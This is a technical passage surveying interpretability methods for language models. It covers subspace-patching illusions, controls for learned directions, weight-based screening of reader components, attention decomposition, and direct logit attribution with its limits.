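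A direction in the residual stream after the same layer passed these tests. Swapping it reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, so the model now usually preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5 per cent when Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction that the query matrices of three name-copying heads can read. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream. The whole signal at a given position has to pass through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. They also checked that each direction in the stream at that point could be read by at least one later component.

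However, a search for readers tests one component at a time, and any single head is insensitive to most directions. A direction in the residual stream could combine a part that varies between prompts but that the head does not read with a part that the head reads but that normally never varies. Swapping the value along this direction would change both parts, so the head would respond and be listed as a reader, although it receives no such signal in ordinary runs.

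### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also rules out good directions. In the three-value network, the obviously correct direction is $(0, 0, 1)$. If we keep only the part of it that the output is sensitive to, the swap from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 per cent of the effect remains.

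That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the correct direction shorter than length one. If the remaining parts of the correct and illusory directions are both rescaled to length one, both regain their full effect. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, more than the correct one. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions when there is only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions and the effect fell sharply.

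Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that a large relative fall in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components share the signal in this task, so one that moves the logits halfway to a different answer matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Each direction in that experiment came from a single pair of facts, so it may simply force one particular answer.

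The two groups hardly differ on where to look for a direction. Wu and colleagues also trained directions in both the residual stream and the MLP, and obtained interchange accuracies of 70 per cent and 4 per cent respectively. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Nobody knows the right route in a real model, so it is hard to measure how often a learned direction works through the wrong one. To measure this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, and switching the pathways off showed which interventions had depended on them. In a task about "he" and "she", when the planted pathways involved neurons outside their normal range,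 between 81 and 100 per cent of successful DAS interventions relied mainly on those pathways.

On the same task, using the patched vector's distance from the nearest natural activation to spot these cases did worse than guessing, because successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They reran each intervention with every later MLP neuron limited to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the logit difference disappeared.

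In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions failed this test. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of successful interventions on subject-verb agreement failed it when DAS was applied at the final token and could not use the main directions of natural variation. So DAS tends to find hidden pathways where they exist, but these models seem to contain few that the test can detect. The test is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of values is unusual.

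### Directions that do more than the whole vector

Replacing the component along a learned direction often changes the output more than replacing the entire stream vector. For example, the residual stream direction of Makelov and colleagues gives 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream at that position. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole.

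Let $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the stream vector, taken halfway between the two runs. The logit difference here is the source's answer minus the base's. To first order, which means ignoring the curvature of the later layers, replacing the whole vector changes it by $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping only the coordinate along $d$ changes it by

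$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

If $d_1, \dots, d_D$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span the stream, their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{D} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta$$

Swapping along one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole vector only if the remaining directions together have an opposite effect. For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Replacing the whole vector has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along $\Delta$. The direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.207. The extra 0.207 arises because the swap moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same in both prompts. If $w$ is $(0, 1)$ instead, replacing the whole vector has no effect, but swapping along the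 halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the subspace illusion, with $\Delta$ as the disconnected part and $w$ as the dormant part.

When all pairs of prompts share the same gradient direction, changing one direction can have at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the effect of changing the whole vector, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the average change. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this angle at the final position after the last layer, in tasks with two possible answers. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which allows an effect up to about 3.3 times that of changing the whole vector.

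At that last site, replacing the whole vector reproduces the source run's output exactly, so any larger effect overshoots what the model does on the source prompt. Across fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters, the median effect of DAS was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the whole vector. DAS usually minimises the cross-entropy of the source's answer, which keeps falling as that answer becomes more probable, so training continues past the point where the direction reproduces the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to the squared difference between the direction's effect and the total effect of the source prompt. After training from the same starting directions, the direction's effect was a median of 3.0 per cent from the total effect.

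Earlier in the network, a single site usually carries only part of the total effect. In six models of up to a billion parameters, the effect of the DAS direction exceeded that of the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Training with a squared-error loss still overshot the whole vector's effect when the target was the total effect, but came close when the target was the whole vector's effect. Differences of means also came close without any training on the output, which is a good reason to prefer them when looking for components that read a feature.

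Much of the excess depends on attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values from the base run, the excess fell by 58 per cent, but the whole vector's effect fell by only 10 per cent. Against a stricter reference, which also counts what the vector adds when another region of the sentence is replaced at the same time, attention accounted for 47 to 56 per cent of the excess, depending on the model. In one example, a movie review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9 per cent of the total effect. Replacing only the DAS direction moved it by 86 per cent, or by 9 per cent with attention held fixed.

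If $a$ is the gradient of a head's attention score with respect to the stream vector, replacing the whole vector changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$. Swapping only along $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, which can be large even when $a \cdot \Delta$ is zero. A search would then list the head as a reader of $d$, although the actual difference $\Delta$ between the prompts does not change how much the head attends to that position.

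Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers check any result about a learned direction by also replacing the whole vector at the same site, once alone and once together with one other region of the same layer. The larger of the two effects that the site adds is the baseline. Researchers would then report the direction's effect as a ratio to this baseline and attribute any excess over it to how the direction was chosen. If the direction has a positive effect but the whole vector does not, the direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz also propose repeating the swap with attention held fixed in every case.

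The check compares only the sizes of the effects, so the illusory direction in the three-value network passes because it has exactly the same effect as the whole vector. Even when the whole vector has no effect, later components may still read the direction and cancel each other out.

### Prompt pairs, layers and positions

A swap transfers every difference between the prompts that lies along $d$, so the prompts should differ in only one property. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that positions correspond. For example, Liu and Chen used singular and plural versions of phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and kept only the pairs that the model answered correctly with a logit difference above 1.

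Published pairs sometimes differ in more than the feature under study. The CausalGym benchmark's number-agreement tasks change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS overshot by about as much as before. Changing the noun alone had no effect on the output on average, so the flaw was harmless in this case.

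The patch has to come after the components that write the feature and before those that read it. Wu and colleagues followed the name-position signal through GPT-2 small by training a separate direction at each point. At the final token, interchange accuracy was about 11 per cent before layer 8 and 69 per cent after it. At earlier tokens it was close to zero, and patching the 16 preceding tokens together gave only 3 per cent. A patch before layer 8 would therefore miss most of the signal, and a patch after layer 10 would miss the readers in layers 9 and 10.

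A property can also be present at several positions. In the movie review, both an adjective and a verb expressed the sentiment. Replacing the vector at only one of these words in layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer, because later components still received the old sentiment from the other word.

### Random directions as controls

Repeating the experiment with random directions is a common control, but it is a very weak test for a swap. The effects of $D$ perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole vector, so a random direction has on average $1/D$ of that effect, or about 0.13 per cent in GPT-2 small. Almost any direction related to the prompts will have a larger effect, partly because two prompts differ very little along a random direction and swapping it hardly changes the stream.

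The control should therefore move the stream as far as the real intervention does, and its direction should resemble those along which activations actually vary. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. The paper also recommends against a direction that points from the current activation towards another one, because it contains the negative of the current activation. Such directions changed the output more, which made the comparison unfair. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the difference between the activations of randomly paired texts, which is closer still to a difference between matched prompts. This control differs from the real direction only in lacking a consistent meaning.

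A second direction trained on arbitrary labels is a fairer control for a trained direction than even a good random one, because training can find an effect where a random draw would not. CausalGym subtracts this control's score from the real direction's score. Using CausalGym's published tables, Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate that DAS was no more selective on the median task than replacing the whole vector at seven of nine model sizes.

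### What must hold before looking for readers

The coordinate along the direction has to differ between matched prompts that were not used to find the direction, and the new value should be one that such prompts produce. If the question includes whether the model uses the feature, swapping the coordinate at the chosen site should also change the output as expected, and by more than a random change of the same size does. Swapping the whole vector at that site should also have an effect, and swapping only the coordinate should not have a much larger one.

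A direction like the one in the three-value network can still meet these conditions. One way to test whether $d$ has a dormant part is to project it onto the space spanned by the differences between real prompts, rescale it to length one and repeat the swap. In the three-value network, this turns the illusory direction into $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping along this new direction has the same effect on the output but leaves the dormant value at zero. If the original and projected directions affect different components, the projected one gives more reliable evidence of what those components read in ordinary runs.

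## Screening the weights for components that could read the direction

A component can read a direction $d$ directly only if its input weights respond to $d$, apart from a small effect of normalisation. Multiplying $d$ by the input weights of every later component therefore gives a list of possible readers without running the model. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Screening all of them takes one multiplication per weight matrix, while patching them would take a separate run for every component and prompt.

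### How strongly each component responds

The weights act on the normalised stream, so the first step is to fold the normalisation gain into them. With layer normalisation, one also subtracts the mean of $d$'s entries from each entry. The responses are then:

| Where $d$ enters | Response | Meaning of a large value |
|---|---|---|
| A head's query | $\lVert W_Q d \rVert$ | The direction can change where the head attends from this position |
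| A head's key | $\lVert W_K d \rVert$ | It can change how much later positions attend to this one |
| A head's value | $\lVert W_V d \rVert$ | The head can carry it to positions that attend to this one |
| MLP neuron $j$ | $w_j \cdot d$ | It moves the neuron towards firing, or away if negative |
| Unembedding, token $v$ | $u_v \cdot d$ | It raises or lowers the logit of $v$ |

A neuron in a gated MLP has two dot products with the direction $d$, one for its gate weights and one for its up weights. For two competing answers $a$ and $b$, the useful product at the unembedding is $(u_a - u_b) \cdot d$, which corresponds to their logit difference.

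The norms for a head depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves every attention score the same but doubles $\lVert W_Q d \rVert$. It is safer to measure the whole circuit, using $\lVert W_K^\top W_Q d \rVert$ for the query, $\lVert W_Q^\top W_K d \rVert$ for the key, and $\lVert W_O W_V d \rVert$ for the value. These products also exclude any part of the query that no key can match and any part of the value that the head never writes.

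Many models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product of the query and key matrices therefore changes with the distance between the two tokens. Rotation does not change a vector's length, so $\lVert W_Q d \rVert$ and $\lVert W_K d \rVert$ stay the same.

### A baseline from random directions

Every head responds to almost every direction to some extent. A head in GPT-2 small reads 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a random unit vector has about 29 per cent of its length within those 64. The response therefore needs a comparison. For a random unit vector, the average of $\lVert W d \rVert^2$ is $\lVert W \rVert_F^2 / D$, where $\lVert W \rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio

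$$R(W, d) = \frac{\sqrt{D}\,\lVert W d \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

is therefore about 1 for a random direction. If a GPT-2 head responded equally to all 64 dimensions, $R$ could not exceed 3.46, and about 95 per cent of random directions would fall between 0.83 and 1.17. Real matrices respond to some dimensions more than others, which widens this range, so it is best to draw a few thousand random directions and see where $d$ falls among them.

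For a neuron, the equivalent measure is the cosine between $w_j$ and $d$. Its standard deviation for random directions is $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. A cosine of 0.1 is unusual for any one neuron, but about 200 of the 36,864 neurons would exceed it in absolute value by chance, and the largest would be about 0.15. Small responses from many neurons can also add up, so $R$ is worth calculating for each MLP layer's whole input matrix too.

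As in swap experiments, random directions are a weak control because the weights may respond most to directions along which the residual stream varies. A stricter baseline uses differences between the activations of randomly paired texts, scaled to unit length.

### Heads that read belief-tracking subspaces

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used projection norms to look for readers in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model stories in which two people each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. Patching the final token showed that, between layers 34 and 52, its residual stream encodes whether the answer is the first or second drink in the story. After layer 56, it encodes the drink itself.

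For each stage, they computed the singular vectors of 500 recorded activations (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations extend along them). They then trained a mask to select the vectors whose replacement produced the expected answer. To find the heads that read the selected vectors, they scaled each column of a layer's query matrix to length one and calculated, for each head $i$,

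$$\lVert \tilde{W}_Q^{(i)} S \rVert_F$$

where $S$ has the selected vectors as its columns. With a single vector, this is the query norm from the table, apart from the scaling. The heads with large norms were mostly in later layers, which agrees with the patching result that the model looks up the drink between layers 52 and 56. The value matrices gave a similar result for the subspace that encodes the drink. The agreement concerns layers, however, and does not establish that the answer depends on any particular head in the list.

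The scaling step could also mislead. Each column holds a layer's weights on one stream coordinate, so scaling the columns gives every coordinate the same total weight. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the query matrices of Llama models read massive coordinates only weakly. Scaling removes this difference, so the unscaled norm is safer for a direction that includes massive coordinates.

### Composition scores and low-rank channels

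A related measure compares two components instead of a component and a direction. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, estimates how much of what one matrix writes a later matrix can read:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the OV matrix of an earlier head, and $W_2$ is the QK or OV matrix of a later one. If the earlier head could write only along $d$, the score would be $\lVert W_2 d \rVert / \lVert W_2 \rVert_F$, which is $R/\sqrt{D}$.

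Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, tested the score on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work on indirect object identification had already connected. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k r_k^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $r_k$, and writes along another, $p_k$. Most pieces are unrelated to a given later head, and they had hidden the one or two that are related. For example, one piece of head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the head's average when paired with head 9.9, which copies the correct name. Head 8.6 is an inhibition head, meaning it steers head 9.9 away from the repeated name. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant piece, and head 3.0, which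 detects repeated words, used two pieces to communicate with them.

Merullo and colleagues started from one such piece and recovered much of the known circuit from the weights alone. They also tested the pieces in the running model. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of an inhibition head generally reduced head 9.9's preference for attending to the correct name by 7 to 14 per cent, although the deletion in head 7.3 had little effect. Swapping the signals in these channels between matched prompts reduced the logit difference by 97.5 per cent, and the model then gave the expected other name in 35 per cent of cases.

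The method failed for keys. Head 4.11 attends to the previous token and writes a signal that head 5.5 reads through its key matrix to continue repeated patterns, but no single piece stood out for this pair. This is probably because the signal has to identify the previous token, and one or two dimensions are too few to distinguish a whole vocabulary. A screen for a single direction could also miss the readers of such a feature. Merullo and colleagues also could not calculate query and key scores for models with rotary embeddings.

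### The signal behind one attention decision

Weights cannot reveal which of a head's 64 channels matters on a given prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, answered this by adding activations from a single run. Using the same decomposition for a head's QK matrix, they wrote the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ as

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (p_k \cdot x_t)(r_k \cdot x_s)$$

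For heads that attended mainly to one token, a few terms usually accounted for the score. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. If the terms were 4, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, they would discard the last three, which sum to zero. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. They then looked for earlier heads that wrote along the remaining vectors. This narrowing matters because most earlier heads write something into the subspaces that a later head's queries and keys can read.

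They developed this idea into attention-causal communication (ACC), which looks for a small set of signals whose removal would stop the head from attending to the token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined it into ACC++, where each candidate signal is now one earlier component's output along one singular vector of the head's QK matrix. ACC++ ranks the candidates by integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. It then removes candidates one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and recalculates the softmax after each removal until the attention weight falls below a threshold. It applies the rotary rotation to the token vectors beforehand, so each head still has a single QK matrix.

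The original method, ACC, chose components and singular vectors separately and replaced the softmax with a linear approximation, so it included many irrelevant components. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, ACC traced an average of 7,086 connections per prompt, compared with 215 for ACC++. Most of the remaining signals used only one singular vector.

The same calculation works for a feature direction. Suppose a swap changes the coordinate of $x_t$ along $d$ by $\delta$, with the normalisation held fixed. The head's score for each position $s$ then changes by

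$$\delta\; d^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_s$$

and applying the softmax to the new scores gives the new attention weights. Everything else in the head's query input stays the same, so any change in attention is due to the query reading $d$ directly. If the scores change equally for every $s$, the attention weights do not change at all, however large $\lVert W_Q d \rVert$ is. A separate calculation is necessary for the value matrix.

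The result applies only to the prompt analyzed. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 receives very different signals depending on which of the two names comes first. Their method also cannot determine which earlier signals caused an MLP layer to write a signal, only that the layer wrote it.

### Weighting connections by coactivation

Another way to add information about real text is to count how often two features are active together. This approach uses transcoders, trained substitutes for MLP layers whose many features are rarely active. Each feature has a vector through which it reads the stream, $e_j$, and one or more vectors that it writes. The virtual weight $V_{ij}$ between an earlier feature $i$ and a later feature $j$ is the dot product of what $i$ writes and $e_j$. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) multiplies this by a statistic of their activations,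 $a_i$ and $a_j$, over a large body of text:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The fraction is the average activation of $i$, with more weight on tokens where $j$ is more active. Multiplying by it reduces a virtual weight of 0.9 to 0 if the two features are never active together, and raises a virtual weight of 0.2 to 0.6 if the fraction is 3.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, used TWERA to distinguish features that look alike. When asked the colour of grass, a model activated two features that both responded to the word "green" in similar texts and raised the logits of similar tokens. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. TWERA connected the first to later features about naming colours and the second to features about hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers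 asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

They then collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer, with different information about them each time. The researchers put the correct feature in every position in the list twice, and scored its predicted rank $r$ among $n$ features as $(r-1)/(n-1)$. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

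| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens whose logits it raises most | 0.446 |
| Texts, plus later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The later features helped much more than the tokens did, but the best result is closer to guessing than to a perfect score. In a group of five, 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. With only ten groups, a few could account for much of the difference. Goel and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

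They expect the approach to extend to any vector in the residual stream. For a feature direction $d$, $V$ becomes $e_j \cdot d$, and $a_i$ becomes the coordinate $d \cdot h$ minus its average over many texts. The statistic can mislead, though, because a tiny virtual weight can get a high score if the two features often occur together. This may happen through indirect reading, where another component reads $d$ and activates the later feature.

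### Why weight overlap is only a screen

A component with large weights on a direction may never receive that direction in a situation where it matters. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and calculated the virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The token "IN" had its largest direct weight on the logit of "utions", a token that never followed it in the training data. Such weights arise because the model must fit many connections through a residual stream with few dimensions. Large weights are not always accidental, though. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text raised the logits of Chinese characters, as expected.

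Other inputs can also cancel the direction's effect on a component. One feature in the same model responded to newlines, but its largest positive weights came from token positions. Position also reached the feature through attention, and that contribution almost exactly offset the direct one. The feature still counts as a reader of position, because changing only the direct input would change its total input, but position has little net influence on whether it fires.

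The output may not depend on a component even if that component reads the direction. In GPT-2 small, a piece of head 8.3 has the highest composition score with head 9.9 of any head. But when Merullo and colleagues deleted that piece, head 9.9's preference for the correct name, normally about 0.7, fell by less than 0.01. Head 8.3 tends to attend to plausible continuations, for example from "eating" to "pork", so the connection may matter in other texts.

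Turner and colleagues estimated how common ineffective connections are by removing the virtual weights with the least effect on the output. Removing 70 per cent of them raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing the smallest 70 per cent instead did much more damage, so some of the smallest weights are important. A strict cut-off on size would therefore discard real readers along with irrelevant components, and patching can only identify those readers if they stay on the list.

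The screen also misses any effect that a direction has only through normalisation. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) found that, in models trained to do addition, changing vector lengths by up to about 10 per cent moved attention to a different token in about 1 per cent of cases.

Finally, screening the weights cannot distinguish between components that write along the same direction. Suppose an early head copies a sentiment coordinate from an adjective to the end of the sentence, writing it along the same direction $d$. A later head with a large $\lVert W_V d \rVert$ will respond to both the original and the copy. To test whether it reads the original directly, we have to change the coordinate at the adjective while holding the copy fixed.

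## Direct logit attribution: what the unembedding reads

The unembedding is the easiest reader to study because no component comes after it and, apart from normalisation, it is linear. Direct logit attribution therefore needs only one ordinary run to calculate how much each component's output, or a feature direction, contributes to the logits through the unembedding.

### Dividing the logits among components

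Let $o_c$ be the vector that component $c$ adds to the stream at the final position, so that $h_L = h_0 + \sum_c o_c$. Let $r$ be the root mean square of the entries of $h_L$, by which RMSNorm divides. Finally, let $w = u_a - u_b$ be the difference between the unembedding rows of two answers, with the normalisation gain folded in. The logit difference is then

$$z_a - z_b = \frac{w \cdot h_L}{r} = \frac{w \cdot h_0}{r} + \sum_c \frac{w \cdot o_c}{r}$$

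Each term in the sum is one component's share of the logit difference. The shares add up exactly to that difference if every term uses the value of $r$ recorded in the run, which amounts to freezing the final normalisation. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, and the learned bias adds a constant.

A feature direction $d$ has a share of $(d \cdot h_L)(w \cdot d)/r$. A swap that changes its coordinate by $\delta$ has a direct effect of $\delta\,(w \cdot d)/r$. This holds only at the position where the model predicts the next token. A sentiment coordinate at the word "awful" has no direct path to a prediction several tokens later, because an attention head has to move it there first.

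As an example, take a two-dimensional stream that ends at $h_L = (7, 1)$, so that $r = \sqrt{(49 + 1)/2} = 5$. The unembedding rows are $(2, 0)$ for "good" and $(1, 2)$ for "bad", so $w = (1, -2)$. The logits are 2.8 and 1.8, which differ by 1.

| Component | Vector it writes | Product with $w$ | Share of the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 3) | −5 | −1.0 |
| Attention head | (4, −1) | 6 | 1.2 |
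| MLP | (2, −1) | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total | (7, 1) | 5 | 1.0 |

Let $d = (0.8, -0.6)$ be a sentiment direction, with $w \cdot d = 2$. The final stream has a coordinate of 5 along $d$ and $r = 5$, so this direction contributes $5 \cdot 2 / 5 = 2$ to the logit difference. The rest of the stream contributes −1. Changing the coordinate from 5 to 3 lowers the logit difference by 0.8 if we hold $r$ fixed, or by 0.76 if we recompute $r$ from the new vector.

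The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same idea to the whole stream at an intermediate layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens produces logits that are the sum of the contributions of everything written so far, except that the normalisation scale comes from $h_\ell$ instead of $h_L$. These logits show what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that earlier work found the logit lens was unreliable in early layers, was biased towards certain tokens, and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

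One can also divide a logit-lens score among features instead of components. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this by treating each unembedding row as a combination of shared features. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a higher logit than "insect", and the features account for 20.43 units of the difference, with an error of −0.06.

### What the direct path leaves out

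Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, sets normalisation aside and writes the contribution of a head's output $a$ to the logits as

$$W_U a + W_U R(a)$$

where $R$ is all the computation that follows. The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the indirect effect. Strictly speaking, the indirect effect is the change in $R$ when $a$ changes, because later components also read the rest of the stream. Direct logit attribution calculates only the first term. In the toy network, head A therefore scores 0, although removing it when $x = 1$ lowers the output by 2. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that measuring the indirect effect requires other methods, such as causal interventions.

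Direct logit attribution agrees well with interventions on the direct path. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a plausible end year. It replaced a component's output with its output on a prompt whose start year ended in 01, but let the change reach the logits only directly, not through other components. For the ten most important neurons in the MLP of layer 10, the results differed from those of the logit lens only in magnitude.

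The direct effect is a much weaker guide to the total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) patched each of the 45 components with the largest direct effects on multiple-choice answers in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Total effects tracked direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had considerably smaller total effects. Another component affected the answer mainly through later heads that pick out the letter of the correct answer.

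Many features have little effect on the logits through the direct path. *Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) found that about a quarter of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models directly predict output tokens. For the other features, a small direct-path share does not mean that the model doesn't use the feature.

### Later components can erase a contribution

A component can have a large share even if a later one removes what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints of such erasure, but gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer, provides a clear case. Head 2 in layer 0 writes a vector that seems to carry positional information. Researchers projected the residual stream onto this vector at each layer, using 300 training texts. Almost all of the vector was still there at the end of layer 1, and almost none after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of those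 heads write in the opposite direction and together cancel about 90 per cent of the vector.

The researchers then subtracted the vector from only the value inputs of the heads in layer 2. This stopped most of the erasure, so the heads that erase the vector do so because they read it. Direct logit attribution gives these heads a share of the opposite sign but cannot show that the share depends on the earlier head.

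To see how misleading the shares could be, the researchers looked for prompts where the first head appeared to matter. After "I went to university at Michigan", the model scores "State" 1.89 higher than "University", and the head has a substantial share of this difference. But when they gave the head unrelated text as input, its share stayed about the same, in this prompt and three others. The shares of the heads with the highest attributions changed greatly under the same test. Because the first head writes much the same vector regardless of the text, it is very unlikely to be what makes "State" likely after "Michigan".

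These four prompts were selected to mislead, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. But across about 30,000 token positions, the head's share had a correlation of −0.72 with the share of what the erasing heads wrote in response to it. The correlation with everything the erasing heads wrote was only −0.16, probably because those heads also have other functions.

Erasure does not affect the total, because the shares of the writer and the erasers cancel. It does matter for a feature direction if the coordinate comes from an intermediate layer, since later components may remove it before the unembedding. Using the final layer's coordinate avoids this, but that coordinate also includes anything later components wrote along the same direction.

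### Effects through the final normalisation

Freezing $r$ leaves out any effect a component has through changing the length of the stream. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that the unembedding does not read, and that this vector is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and three quarters as long. The neuron's share is zero, but the larger denominator shrinks every logit by a fifth, so a logit difference of 4 falls to 3.2. With only two possible answers, the probability of the preferred one would fall from 98.2 to 96.1 per cent.

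GPT-2 small's unembedding turns the 768 dimensions of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but it barely responds to about a dozen directions in the stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) showed that some neurons, called entropy neurons, have large output weights that point almost entirely along these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues studied neurons in the last layer, whose output passes through no other component before the final normalisation. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the normalisation recomputed and then with its denominator frozen. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the effect with the denominator frozen was only a small fraction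 of the total. The researchers found entropy neurons in models from five families, including LLaMA2 7B.

These neurons can have a large effect on confidence. When GPT-2 small reads a passage of 100 tokens twice, it becomes much more certain of its predictions the second time. Preventing one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the first reading made the model more confident still, reducing the entropy of its predictions by up to 70 per cent. The preferred token rarely changes, because the scaling affects every logit in the same proportion. Recording only whether the answer flips will therefore miss this kind of effect. For a feature direction, calculating the direct effect with both the old $r$ and the new one reveals it without another run.

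A component's share of the logit difference can also be real but have little to do with the feature under study. Stolfo and colleagues found other neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. If one answer is more common than the other, such a neuron will contribute to the logit difference whatever the prompt is about.

### Adding indirect effects: the Jacobian lens

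The Jacobian lens extends the logit lens to include what later layers do with a vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the final stream per unit of a very small change in each coordinate at layer $\ell$. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts, over positions $t$, and over the same and all later positions $t'$:

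$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. For a feature direction, $w \cdot J_\ell d$ replaces $w \cdot d$. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that all tokens share the same scale, so normalisation does not affect which tokens rank highest.

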